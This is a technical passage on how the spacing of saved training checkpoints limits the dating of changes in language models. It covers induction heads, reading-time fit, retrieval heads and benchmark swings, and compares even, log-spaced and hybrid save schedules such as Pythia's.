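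Dating a peak is less precise than dating a crossing. The true maximum could lie anywhere between the two neighbours of the checkpoint with the highest value, a range of two intervals. Aoyama and Wilcox cite earlier work that found the best match to reading times at about 2 billion tokens in every Pythia model. Pythia's checkpoint at step 1,000 is at 2.1 billion tokens, and its neighbours are at 1.1 and 4.2 billion. The models' true peaks could differ by nearly a factor of four in token count and still all appear at that checkpoint.

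Chen and colleagues had used a different rule in their work on BERT, which looks for the sharpest upward bend in the curve. For a window of Δ steps, it picks the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This is the rise over the next Δ steps minus the rise over the previous Δ steps, an approximation to the point of greatest acceleration. The rule needs no threshold, but Aoyama and Wilcox preferred their own rule because small fluctuations affect it less.

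When the whole change fits inside one bracket and Δ equals the spacing, the greatest acceleration is always at the last checkpoint before the change. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the greatest-acceleration rule places the change in the invented curve at step 1,000, while the threshold rule places it at step 2,000. Two papers using the same checkpoints could therefore report dates 1,000 steps apart, even with each rule applied correctly.

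Saving checkpoints more often does not help if the window Δ stays long. For a rise much shorter than Δ, the formula's value peaks about Δ/2 before the middle of the rise. For the invented curve with checkpoints every 50 steps, the peak is at step 1,150 when Δ = 50. When Δ = 500, it is at step 950, where the score is still below 0.01.

When no checkpoint exists at the required distance, Chen and colleagues estimate the missing value from the available ones. This makes the formula usable with unevenly spaced checkpoints but adds no information about timing. With straight-line interpolation, for example, the estimated curve can bend only at the checkpoints.

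### Fitted lines

For their onset law, Aoyama and colleagues date the onset to the first knot of a three-line fit, where the flat line meets the rising one. On the invented curve with a checkpoint at every step, the first knot is near step 1,090, when the score is about 0.07. This is closer to the everyday meaning of "onset" than the halfway point is. Because the fit uses all the checkpoints, one noisy value affects it less than it would a threshold rule.

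The knot can fall between checkpoints, so its position can look more precise than the data allow. Two checkpoints on the rise are enough to fix the middle line. With only one, many lines can pass through it, so the knot's position can vary. With none, the fit is equally good wherever the first knot falls in the bracket, so the published onset depends on the fitting program's starting guess. The invented curve has no checkpoints on the rise at a spacing of 500 or 1,000.

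### Distances between output distributions

All of these rules need a metric, so they can only date changes that somebody thought to measure. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, compared what models write at different points in training instead. They took the probabilities that neighbouring checkpoints gave to possible continuations of a prompt and measured how far apart they were. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of the text x before and after a candidate date, their main measure is equivalent to

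distance = ½ × Σ [p(x) − q(x)]² / [p(x) + q(x)]

The measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no text in common. Researchers can average L checkpoints on each side of a candidate date to make the result less sensitive to any single checkpoint. Candidate dates lie halfway between consecutive checkpoints, so the method dates a sudden, lasting change to the midpoint between the checkpoints just before and after it.

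They applied it to Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart (the paper calls the steps "epochs"). With L = 1 and very short prompts, the distance peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each peak came from a temporary change in output at a single outlier checkpoint, though it looked like a transition. The checkpoints on either side were nearly the same as each other. With L = 6, averaging removed the signal from these outliers.

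It is unclear what the outliers were. Some layers' weights changed quickly at around the same times, but Arnold and colleagues leave open whether the two are connected. A fault in the saved files could also produce outliers like these. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, an outlier seen at only one checkpoint could have lasted a single step or almost 2,000. If such episodes typically lasted 100 steps, only one in ten would coincide with a checkpoint, so three outliers would suggest about 30 episodes in the run.

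The method relies on evenly spaced checkpoints. For small changes, the distance grows with the square of the gap between checkpoints, so if a model changes at a constant rate, doubling the gap quadruples the distance. In Pythia, the gap from step 512 to 1,000 is roughly twice the previous one, and the gap from step 1,000 to 2,000 is roughly twice as wide again. Without a correction for spacing, the method could show a peak at these early checkpoints even if nothing unusual happened there.

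### Change-point algorithms

Change-point algorithms search a whole series of measurements for points where its statistical behaviour shifts. Different algorithms can give very different times for the change in the same curve, so using one is not necessarily more objective than picking a threshold by hand.

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a language model on 100 million words and saved it at irregular intervals between steps 100 and 30,800, more often at the start. For each of the 67 categories in the grammar test BLiMP, they tracked how much better the model predicted the grammatical sentences than the ungrammatical ones. They used two methods to date the separation between the two kinds of sentence. Their version of CUSUM picks the checkpoint with the largest difference between the averages before and after it. The other method, from the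 software library ruptures, divides the series into segments that are as uniform as possible.

For the nine categories that the model got right only late in training, CUSUM put the change at step 20,367 on average, and ruptures put it at step 6,994. For 34 categories that the model got right early, the averages were much closer, at 7,351 and 6,234, but the two methods still disagreed widely on individual categories. For sentences that test causative verbs, for example, CUSUM gave step 30,000 and ruptures gave step 8,200.

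The schedule and the formulas probably explain part of this. An average over very few checkpoints is noisy, so the largest difference in averages often falls near one end of a series. Standard CUSUM includes a factor that corrects for this, but the paper's formula does not. Step 350, the second checkpoint, is one of the dates it gives most often. In a table of more than 40 categories, the ruptures dates fall on only five checkpoints, which are 1,350 to 1,950 steps apart.

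Both methods count checkpoints and ignore the number of steps between them. The consequences are clearest in *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026). Rahbar trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from each layer of a model. The index measures how abruptly the classifiers' accuracy rises from one layer to the next. To see how the index changes over training, Rahbar computed it at 19 Pythia checkpoints: step 0, steps doubling from 1 to 512, steps doubling from 1,000 to 64,000, and step 143,000.

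Rahbar then applied PELT, an algorithm that chooses segment boundaries to minimize the variation within segments plus a penalty for each boundary. Each segment had to contain at least three checkpoints. The first three checkpoints cover steps 0 to 2, while the last three cover steps 32,000 to 143,000. PELT therefore could not have placed a change in the last 111,000 steps, or 78 percent of the run.

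In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, PELT found a change at step 256, which places it between the checkpoints at steps 128 and 256. The average index rose 67 percent, from 39.57 before the change to 66.02 after it. These averages cover very different amounts of training, because the first comes from nine checkpoints in the first 128 steps and the second from ten checkpoints in the remaining 142,000-odd steps.

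The rise also seems to depend on a single checkpoint. At step 1,000 the index was near 300, which Rahbar considers a likely artefact of fitting a curve to noisy data. The other nine checkpoints after the change average about 40, almost the same as the average before it. From step 4,000 the index mostly stayed between 10 and 30. Since that stretch is 97 percent of training, an average weighted by steps would probably show a fall.

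Counting in checkpoints on a log-spaced schedule measures time on a logarithmic scale, which suits early training, when models change fastest. But an "average after step 256" then doesn't mean what most readers would expect. Rahbar also concludes that the change came well before induction heads formed, which he places at about step 2,000. According to the onset law, they start forming in Pythia near step 390, so the gap may be much smaller.

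PELT found no change point in the model with 1.4 billion weights, although the index was between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000 and near zero from step 4,000 on. Rahbar suspects that the high values are artefacts here too. Either way, a metric can change without PELT detecting a change point.

### Variation between runs and error from spacing

A change may happen at different steps in different training runs, so even an exact date for one run may not hold for another. The ten runs per model size in *PolyPythias* help to separate this variation from the uncertainty caused by checkpoint spacing. Each run has its own seed, which determines the random starting weights and the order of the data. The checkpoints after step 1,000 are 1,000 steps apart.

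van der Wal and colleagues described each checkpoint by statistics of its weights and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigned every checkpoint to one of five states. They then recorded when each run moved from one state to the next. For the model with 14 million weights, the first move came at step 5,000 on average, with a spread of 700 steps between seeds. When dates are spread over several brackets, the two sources of uncertainty add up as variances:

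observed variance ≈ variance between runs + D²/12

If the published spread is a standard deviation, the observed variance is 490,000, of which checkpoint spacing accounts for about 83,000. The remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 640 steps between runs. The uncertainty of the average over ten seeds is about 220 steps, and saving at every step would only reduce it to about 200. In this case, adding seeds would improve the estimate of the typical date far more than adding checkpoints.

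The contrast is even greater for the 410-million-weight model, whose first move came at step 18,000 on average. The spread across runs was 22,600 steps, even after the researchers left out two unstable runs, so a 289-step error from checkpoint spacing is irrelevant.

In the 160-million-weight model, every seed showed its first move at the step 2,000 checkpoint, so the measured spread was 0. The seeds all changed between the same two checkpoints, but the true dates could still have a standard deviation of up to about 500 steps. The variance formula fails in this case, and only closer checkpoints would reveal the spread, not additional seeds. The agreement may also be due to the learning rate, which finished its initial rise at around the same time in every run.

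Repeated seeds can also help with the order of two changes. If one onset always comes s steps before the other, and the dates vary between runs by at least the spacing, the chance that at least one of n runs has a checkpoint between them is

1 − (1 − s/D)^n

If two onsets are 100 steps apart and checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, using ten runs instead of one raises the chance that at least one checkpoint falls between the onsets from 10 to 65 percent. The gain is much smaller if all the runs change at nearly the same step, because their checkpoints then mostly capture the same stage of the change.

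### What to state with a date

A published date should include both ends of its bracket. For example, if step 2,000 was the 160-million-weight model's first checkpoint in the new state, the change happened between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but if it was the last one in the old state, the change happened between steps 2,000 and 3,000. The bracket should be based on the checkpoints the researchers measured, which may be fewer than those they had. Van der Wal and colleagues used only every tenth checkpoint after step 3,000 for their benchmark tests, so any later change in accuracy has a bracket of 10,000 steps.

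Readers also need the rule used to date the change and its settings, such as the threshold, the window Δ or the minimum segment length, because these can move the date by more than the width of a bracket. They need the exact metric, since an attention pattern and the skill that depends on it may change at different times. They also need the number of seeds and the bracket for each seed. Readers cannot recover the brackets from an average and a spread, and without the brackets they cannot apply methods for interval-censored data or compare the runs with others saved on a different schedule.

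## Findings that coarse spacing missed, misdated or left unresolved

Gaps between measurements have affected published findings. In some studies, measurements began after the change of interest was over. In others, two changes fell between the same pair of checkpoints, or a coincidence of training settings looked like a general law. The hardest cases to judge are recent reports of large changes that appear at one checkpoint and are gone by the next.

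### Records that start too late

In *What do loss curves for LLMs look like?*, Stella Biderman (writing as BlancheMinerva) asked why the loss curve of GPT-NeoX-20B, an open language model with 20 billion weights, lacked the steep initial fall seen in a well-known OpenAI curve. Someone in her group's online chat pointed out that her plot began too late. She had logged the first loss value at step 300, thinking that was early enough to catch anything interesting. But each step used 3.1 million tokens, so by then the model had trained on about 930 million of its roughly 400 billion tokens.

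She puts the end of the steep fall at about 20 million tokens, which the GPT-NeoX run would have reached on its seventh step. The thread also gives it as 0.05 percent of the way through training, which would be 200 million tokens, or about step 65. These figures conflict, and the number of tokens may depend on the batch size, but both points come well before step 300. The run lasted three months and passed everything in OpenAI's plot within the first two days.

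In this case the gap was in the log, and avoiding it would have cost almost nothing.

Gaps in saved weights are common and harder to avoid. Aoyama and colleagues wanted to study the onset of induction heads in existing models, but they ruled out OLMo, a family of open models from the research institute AI2, because its checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart. That spacing put the first trained checkpoint at 4 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox left out BLOOM, another open model, for the same reason. Both teams say only that the heads had probably formed by the first save.

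For OLMo that is a reasonable guess, but not a safe one. At 4 million tokens per step and a context of 2,048 tokens, the onset law would put the start of the rise near step 300. If the step count then doubled during the rise, it would be over by step 600. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, however, induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and a checkpoint at 4 billion would fall inside that window. Researchers could check by computing the prefix-matching score at OLMo's first checkpoint and comparing it with later ones. If the score had already levelled off, the heads formed at some point in the first 1,000 steps, and the released checkpoints could not narrow that down. (New training runs have since filled in some of the missing early steps for two small models, Pythia-14M and OLMo 2 1B.)

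Aoyama and Wilcox describe Pythia as perhaps the only open model family with several sizes and early enough checkpoints. Much of what researchers know about early language model training therefore comes from a single suite with one batch size and save schedule.

Some early work on Pythia did not use its early checkpoints either. *Basic facts about language models during training*, a study of five Pythia models by the AI safety company Conjecture, used 142 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart. Among other things, it measured the singular values of weight matrices, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. In the layers that process each token separately, these values went from a random pattern to a power law by the first trained checkpoint and changed little afterwards. The study could show that this reorganization took at most 1,000 steps, but not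 how it unfolded.

Conjecture also concluded that training tends to be smooth. Smooth curves through points 1,000 steps apart rule out large, lasting jumps in the plotted quantities, because a jump would leave a visible gap between consecutive points, but they could still miss brief excursions that end before the next save. One reader asked whether groups of connected weights ever change together within a few steps. Conjecture replied that most changes in its internal models were smooth too, but that it had hardly looked at correlations between individual weights.

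### Two changes between the same checkpoints

Part of the evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is that the two appear together during training. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weaker for their large models, because they could compare the two changes at only about 15 points in training.

With fewer snapshots, unrelated changes are more likely to fall in the same gap, so a coincidence is weaker evidence that two changes are connected. If each of two unrelated changes were equally likely to fall in any of the 14 gaps between 15 snapshots, they would land in the same gap roughly 7 percent of the time. With the 200 snapshots that the researchers had of each small model, the figure would be 0.5 percent. The real chance of a coincidence is higher in both cases because many abilities develop early in training. For example, if both changes had to fall within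 the same four of the 14 gaps, they would coincide a quarter of the time.

Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models. The small-model evidence is stronger partly because they could also remove the heads after training and watch in-context learning decline, a test that does not depend on checkpoint spacing. More snapshots of the large models would have shown more convincingly that the heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, but would not have replaced that experiment.

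Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, met the same problem between two consecutive Pythia checkpoints. Li tested whether a head's weights show what it will do before it starts doing it, using the heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads rely on. Pythia's heads track position partly by rotating their internal vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. Li measured how much of each head's use of this rotation distinguishes earlier tokens from later ones, and ranked the heads in each model by this measure. A high rank is the signature Li found in finished previous-token heads.

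Li tracked the signature and the behaviour over 22 checkpoints each of the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights. Almost everything happened between two of them:

| Measure, for the model's eventual previous-token head | Step 512 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Percentile of the weight signature among the model's heads | 3 to 4 | 90 to 99 |

Pythia has no public checkpoint between these steps, which are about a billion tokens apart. Li concludes that at this resolution "neither leads".

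By step 512, though, the previous-token score had climbed more than a third of the way from its starting value of about 0.01, while the signature still ranked near the bottom. This is evidence against the signature appearing first, and it supports Li's conclusion that nobody could have used it to pick out the future head in advance. It does not show which of the two finished developing first. A rank can also stay low while the underlying quantity rises, if the quantity rises in other heads as well. The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because Pythia models are trained on the same data in the same order and have the same save schedule.

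Li then tested whether the signature is necessary by training two-layer models from scratch with a penalty that suppressed it. The models still formed working previous-token and induction heads, but took about 1.4 times as long as the usual 940 steps. So the mechanism can develop without the signature. The order of events in Pythia is still unknown, and only checkpoints from between steps 512 and 1,000 could establish it.

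### The two-billion-token hypothesis

People tend to read improbable words more slowly, so psycholinguists use language models' probabilities to predict reading times. The Pythia models predicted reading times best after about 2 billion tokens of training, then got worse at it while still getting better at predicting text. Oh and Schuler reported this peak in 2023 and suggested that the amount of training data was the reason.

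The Pythia models could not test that idea. They all have the same batch size, so 2.1 billion tokens is step 1,000 in every one of them, and anything that depends on the number of steps looks as if it depends on the number of tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox separated the two by training small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes. They saved each model at 500,000 tokens and at every doubling up to 256 million, then every 500 million tokens up to 10 billion. They measured the fit to human reading at each checkpoint as

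gain = log-likelihood of the reading times with the model's probabilities − log-likelihood without them

The peak moved with the transition in which induction heads and attention to grammatically related words appear. That transition came at about 2 billion tokens in Pythia and about 64 million in the GPT-2 models that the researchers examined most closely. The pattern held in all four collections of reading times except MECO, which has known errors such as misaligned and repeated words.

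Checkpoint spacing explains only a small part of the roughly 33-fold difference between 64 million and 2.1 billion tokens. A peak recorded at 2.1 billion tokens on Pythia's schedule could lie anywhere between 1.1 and 4.2 billion, and one recorded at 64 million on the GPT-2 schedule could lie anywhere between 32 and 128 million. Even if the Pythia peak were at the bottom of its range and the GPT-2 peak at the top, the Pythia peak would still come after more than eight times as many tokens.

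The batch size could account for the whole factor of 33. According to the onset law, the token count at which induction heads start to form grows with the batch size to the power 0.63. Aoyama and Wilcox used batches of 4 sequences in at least one of their experiments, and Pythia used 1,024. (One of their captions says 2,048, which is Pythia's context length.) At equal context lengths, the law gives

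(1,024 / 4)^0.63 ≈ 33

The close match is weaker evidence for the law than it appears, because the law was fitted partly to Pythia and the GPT-2 models also differed from Pythia in size and training data. The peak also moved among GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, and that comparison does not have this weakness.

The shared batch size led to the wrong explanation, and the checkpoint spacing made that explanation look more exact than it was. Saving the same Pythia runs more often would have given a more precise figure than 2 billion, but revealing the mistake required runs with different settings.

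It is less clear that the transition itself makes the fit to human reading decline. Aoyama and Wilcox switched off individual heads to test whether a head's specialization correlated with its effect on the fit. None of the 200 correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests. Penalizing attention between grammatically related words during training tended to improve the final fit, but penalizing copying had mixed effects. The fit also declined in one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, so those heads cannot be the whole explanation.

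### A late rise in retrieval heads

Retrieval heads are attention heads that find a requested piece of information far back in a long text. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, looked for them by hiding a random passphrase in a long passage and asking the model for it. A head counted as a retrieval head if, in more than 10 percent of trials, it attended most strongly to the passphrase when the model was about to answer. Disabling the 87 retrieval heads Bayram found in the finished OLMo 2 7B cut the model's accuracy from 100 percent to zero, while disabling 87 random other heads had no effect.

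Bayram then counted retrieval heads at 45 checkpoints from the main stage of that model's training, covering 84 to 3,859 billion tokens. The count stayed near 100 until step 480,000 (2,014 billion tokens), then rose about 3.5-fold to between 300 and 449. Bayram describes the rise as abrupt but does not claim that it is a phase transition in any formal sense.

Whether the rise was "abrupt" depends on the scale. The checkpoints are on average 86 billion tokens apart, or about 20,000 steps. That is 34 times as many tokens as the whole window in which induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' models. The rise could have taken one step or thousands within such a gap. It was still fast relative to the length of the run, since a change that started at that point and lasted one average gap would have an end-to-start ratio of only 1.04. It therefore meets the definition of a transition, if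 the count is reliable.

The count of retrieval heads depends on a threshold, so it could jump even if many heads strengthened slowly, as long as they crossed 10 percent at about the same time. The average score over all heads would help to show whether that happened. Oddly, the finished model has only 87 retrieval heads, while the later checkpoints have more than 300. The difference could come from the length of the test passages, which affects the count, or from the finished model's further training. The first checkpoint already had about 100 retrieval heads, so the study cannot show when they first appeared.

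At step 700,000 the count dropped to 112, with values of 300 to 400 on either side. Bayram's method for dating the rise sensibly ignores this dip. But if the dip was real, the model lost about two thirds of its retrieval heads and got them back within roughly 40,000 steps. The increase at step 480,000 might then be the first of several switches between two states rather than the one-time formation of a new structure.

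### Drops seen at a single checkpoint

A strange result at one checkpoint can come from a real but temporary change in the model, a damaged file or a mistake in the test. A lasting transition can look the same at first if it happened just before the latest available checkpoint. A few checks help to tell these apart:

| Explanation | Same test on a fresh copy of the checkpoint | Nearest checkpoints | Unrelated tests on the same checkpoint |
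|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting transition | Same result | Later ones agree | Often normal |
| Temporary change in the model | Same result | Normal, unless they are close enough to fall within the change | Often normal |
| File damaged in copying or conversion | Normal | Normal | Usually poor |
| Mistake in the test | Normal once corrected | Normal, unless the mistake affects them too | Normal |

If the file was already damaged when the training program wrote it, downloading it again will not help, and the answer has to come from the other two checks. For the dip in OLMo 2, a sensible start would be to repeat Bayram's count and run a few ordinary benchmarks on a new download.

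*K2-Horizon* reports a similar drop in the K2 Team's model with 3.7 billion weights during mid-training, a later phase with more carefully selected data and longer contexts. At step 20,000 of the first stage, the model's score fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. By the next evaluation, both scores were higher than before the drop. The team's largest model had brief drops on two other benchmarks in its last stage of mid-training.

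The K2 Team points out that the training loss did not spike. This makes it unlikely that the running model had broken down, but the saved copy could still have been damaged during saving or conversion, because the training program computes the loss from the weights in memory. A real but narrow drop in the model's ability is also possible, since it might barely change the average loss. The model might also have briefly changed the way it writes its answers, so that the scoring program marked correct ones as wrong.

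If the evaluations were 5,000 steps apart, like most of the checkpoints the team kept, the drop could have lasted anywhere from one step to nearly 10,000. The training program saved about every 250 steps, so checkpoints near steps 19,750 and 20,250 probably existed at some point. If the team had kept them, researchers could have tested whether the drop extended that far. With only the checkpoint from step 20,000, they can still repeat the benchmarks and read the model's answers, which should at least reveal any scoring problem.

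### Models that switch back and forth

Single-checkpoint drops may be more than isolated accidents. Wen, Wu and colleagues reported in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (May 2026) that language models often switch between following a shallow pattern and solving the actual problem, a behavior they call mode-hopping. In one test, the model sees arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. It answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the subtraction.

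On this test, the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 3 scored 81 percent at 2.17 trillion tokens, zero at 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent at 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues found similar swings on other tests and in Apertus, another open model family. One test required the model to learn from examples that "positive" and "negative" had swapped meanings, and another required it to resist answers that merely sound true.

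A damaged file is an unlikely explanation. A damaged model should also do badly on other tasks, but accuracy changed smoothly over training on ten ordinary datasets, including mathematics problems and general knowledge. Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the correct answer and the pattern answer, so a model that scored zero preferred the pattern answer every time, whereas one that was guessing would have scored around 50 percent.

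They also looked for simpler causes. The swings appeared in the probabilities as well as in the accuracy, so they do not come only from counting each answer as right or wrong. Rewording the questions gave strongly correlated results, so chance variation in the wording is an unlikely cause. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Differences between checkpoints also carried over into later training. A checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on these tests generalized better after fine-tuning than one from 4.9 trillion that did poorly.

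These results are good evidence that the swings are real changes in the models. Wen and colleagues also claim that the two modes are distinct algorithms, run by distinct circuits that compete for limited capacity. Their evidence for this is weaker, because most of their tests measure the model's answers and not how it computes them. When they continued training an OLMo 3 checkpoint on selected data, they could steer it steadily towards either the pattern or the subtraction. With randomly chosen data, it kept switching. This suggests that recent training data influences which behaviour dominates, whether or not separate circuits are involved.

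The length of each episode is unknown. The zero at 2.19 trillion tokens lies between two good results, so that episode lasted less than 40 billion tokens, but it could have been far shorter. To test how stable a checkpoint's behaviour was, the researchers trained it for one extra step on a randomly chosen document, and the probabilities hardly moved even at a high learning rate. The models therefore probably don't flip from one step to the next. An episode could still last anywhere from a few steps to thousands, and only closely spaced checkpoints around a swing could narrow that range.

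The number of swings is uncertain for the same reason. OLMo 3 has hundreds of public checkpoints and Apertus a little over 40, so seeing fewer swings in Apertus would not mean that it was more stable. A researcher with a handful of checkpoints might see no swings and conclude that the model had improved steadily. Each swing is fast enough to count as a transition, but "fluctuation" describes the pattern better because the model keeps returning to its earlier behaviour.

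### When wide spacing was enough

Widely spaced checkpoints have worked well for slow changes. Conjecture found that the overall size of the weights in Pythia's token-by-token layers rose quickly, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then declined or levelled off. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are more than sufficient to show a curve that broad. Such spacing is also more than sufficient for the slow changes that Li observed after previous-token heads had formed. Over the following 296 billion tokens, most other heads gradually lost much of the rotational structure they had from their random starting weights, while the previous-token heads kept it.

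Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used public checkpoints to follow another slow change. They recorded the vector that a model produces at the end of each of 15,000 text sequences and measured how many directions those vectors make use of:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p(i) × ln p(i))

Here p(i) is the share of total variance along direction i. If the vectors varied equally along ten directions and not at all along the others, the effective rank would be 10.

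In both Pythia and OLMo 2, the effective rank fell briefly at the start, then grew two- to threefold and later shrank. The last two phases were long enough to appear under two different save schedules. The initial fall was much shorter and happened while the learning rate was rising, so timing it would require early checkpoints.

Ordinary benchmark scores usually need few checkpoints as well. Wen and colleagues got smooth curves on ten standard datasets at the same checkpoints where scores on their own tests swung wildly, so a few of those checkpoints would have shown nearly the same benchmark trend. Drops like the K2-Horizon model's 28 points on MMLU-Pro are the exception. That model's benchmark curve would have looked smooth if the K2 Team had skipped the evaluation at step 20,000.

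## Even, log-spaced and hybrid save schedules

Checkpoints thousands of steps apart are close enough to show a slow change late in training, but they can miss an early change that starts and finishes within a few hundred steps. Developers who can keep only a limited number of checkpoints can space them evenly over the run, let the gaps grow by a constant factor (a log-spaced schedule), or start with log-spaced saves and then switch to even spacing (a hybrid schedule).

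### What each schedule costs

Saving every D steps produces T/D checkpoints in a run of T steps. A change near step t can then be located only to within D steps, which is a fraction D/t of the training so far. With saves every 1,000 steps, this fraction is 100 percent at step 1,000, 10 percent at step 10,000 and 1 percent at step 100,000.

On a log-spaced schedule, each save comes at r times the step of the previous one. Starting from step t0, the number of saves needed to reach step T is

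n = ln(T/t0) / ln(r)

A bracket that starts at step t ends at step r × t, so it is (r − 1) × t steps wide. As a fraction of t, the uncertainty is therefore r − 1 throughout the run. This is 100 percent if the step number doubles at each save and 10 percent if r is 1.1. But the number of steps between saves keeps growing.

A hybrid schedule should switch where the two kinds of gap are equally wide, which is where (r − 1) × t = D, or

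t = D / (r − 1)

Switching earlier creates one bracket with a ratio larger than r, and switching later creates gaps wider than D.

The table compares five schedules for a run of 143,000 steps, the same length as Pythia's. The counts include step 0. Up to step 10, consecutive steps differ by a factor of more than 1.1, so schedules with a ratio of 1.1 save at every step in that range. Bracket widths are approximate.

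| Schedule | Saves | Bracket near step 100 | Near step 1,000 | Near step 10,000 | Near step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 steps | 144 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Factor of 2 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Factor of 1.1 | 112 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Factor of 2, then every 1,000 (Pythia) | 154 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Factor of 1.1 to step 10,000, then every 1,000 | 217 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

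A schedule that multiplies the step number by 1.1 between saves throughout training would let researchers date early changes about ten times as precisely as Pythia's schedule does, with 42 fewer saves. But it would include only 28 saves after step 10,000, compared with Pythia's 133.

### Pythia's early saves and the gap after them

The Pythia schedule consists of step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every 1,000th step up to 143,000. With r = 2 and D = 1,000, the formula puts the switch at step 1,000, which is where the schedule's even spacing begins. The ratio between neighbouring checkpoints stays at about 2 until step 2,000, then falls to 1.5 and reaches 1.1 by step 10,000.

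The first release of Pythia had no early checkpoints, so Conjecture's analysis of it began at step 1,000. Biderman and colleagues added them when they retrained the whole suite, so that researchers could study early training and easily access the random starting weights. The new models replaced the old ones on March 31, 2023. They also halved the batch size of three models and made the learning-rate schedules consistent when retraining, so the early checkpoints come from different runs than the checkpoints first released.

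Doubling the step number from one save to the next was too coarse between steps 512 and 2,000. The previous-token heads that Li tracked developed mostly between steps 512 and 1,000, and induction heads probably form somewhere between steps 300 and 2,400. The learning rate also stops rising at step 1,430, between two saves.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found another change in the same stretch. They studied the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. They split it into features, each a direction shared by a group of tokens, and tracked them through 32 checkpoints. Six measures of change, including how much the features' strengths shifted and how far their directions turned, peaked together between steps 512 and 1,600 in all three Pythia models they examined.

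Those limits are less exact than they look. He and colleagues only considered windows that began at a checkpoint, and they made every window half a power of ten wide. Only two checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000, fall inside the window they selected. When they repeated the analysis on random samples of features from the model with 1 billion weights, 283 of 400 samples gave the same window and the other 117 gave the next one, from step 1,000 to about 3,200. The readout clearly changed early, but it is impossible to tell from the saved checkpoints whether it changed before, during or after induction heads formed.

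Keeping the ratio at or below 1.1 up to step 10,000 would take at least 89 saves, while Pythia has 21. Covering only steps 320 to 2,400 this closely would take about 22 saves where Pythia has three, raising the total for the whole run from 154 to 173.

Dropping the earliest checkpoints to make room for these would be a mistake. In the model with 1 billion weights, 24 percent of the readout features were strong at first and later faded. When He and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same model with 32 checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share fell to 0.02 percent. Without the first checkpoints, the method found almost none of these features. Their exact share means little, since it ranged from 24 to 41 percent depending on how many features the method could use, but that variation is much too small to explain the drop.

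### Schedules in other studies and releases

Researchers who train their own small models can choose a schedule to suit their question. Aoyama and colleagues saved at 250,000 and 500,000 tokens, then every million up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion. The round numbers are convenient, but the ratio between consecutive saves jumps from 1.1 to 2 after 10 million tokens and again after 100 million. A log-spaced schedule with 30 saves over the same range would have a constant ratio of 1.33.

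Aoyama and Wilcox saved at doubling token counts until the next save would have come at 512 million tokens, then switched to saving every 500 million. The formula recommends switching at almost exactly that point. They matched their saves to Pythia's over the first 10 billion tokens, which let them compare the two model families after equal amounts of training.

Manna and colleagues use an irregular schedule that has closely spaced early saves when measured in steps, but not relative to the step count. The step count grows by a factor of about 3.5 between the saves at steps 100 and 350, and again between those at 350 and 1,250, whereas the saves near the end are less than 10 percent apart. The later saves give good support to their conclusion that the model's main grammatical preferences were in place by about step 6,000, but the schedule gives little evidence of the order in which those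 preferences appeared during the first 1,250 steps.

Large public releases tend to have later first checkpoints. Ai2's *OLMo* repository offers checkpoints of the OLMo 2 models at least every 1,000 steps. The 7-billion-weight model also has a few earlier ones, which is one reason He and colleagues chose it for comparison with Pythia. They rejected several other families, partly because the first checkpoints came too late.

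| Models | First checkpoint after step 0 | Later checkpoints | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Step 1 (2.1 million tokens) | Doubling to step 512, then every 1,000 steps | Biderman and colleagues |
| Small GPT-2 models, onset law | 250,000 tokens | 29 more, to 1 billion tokens | Aoyama and colleagues |
| Small GPT-2 models, reading times | 500,000 tokens | Doubling to 256 million tokens, then every 500 million | Aoyama and Wilcox |
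| OPT model trained on 100 million words | Step 100 | Steps 350 and 1,250, then irregular | Manna and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 7B | Step 150 (about 630 million tokens) | Steps 600, 700, 850, 900 and 1,000, then at least every 1,000 steps | He and colleagues; Ai2 |
| Olmo 3 | Step 1,000 or later | Hundreds | He and colleagues |
| TinyLlama | Step 5,000 (10 billion tokens) | – | He and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 | Step 40,000 (94 billion tokens) | Every 40,000 steps | He and colleagues |

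EPFL's *Apertus* announcement also lists intermediate checkpoints among the released files.

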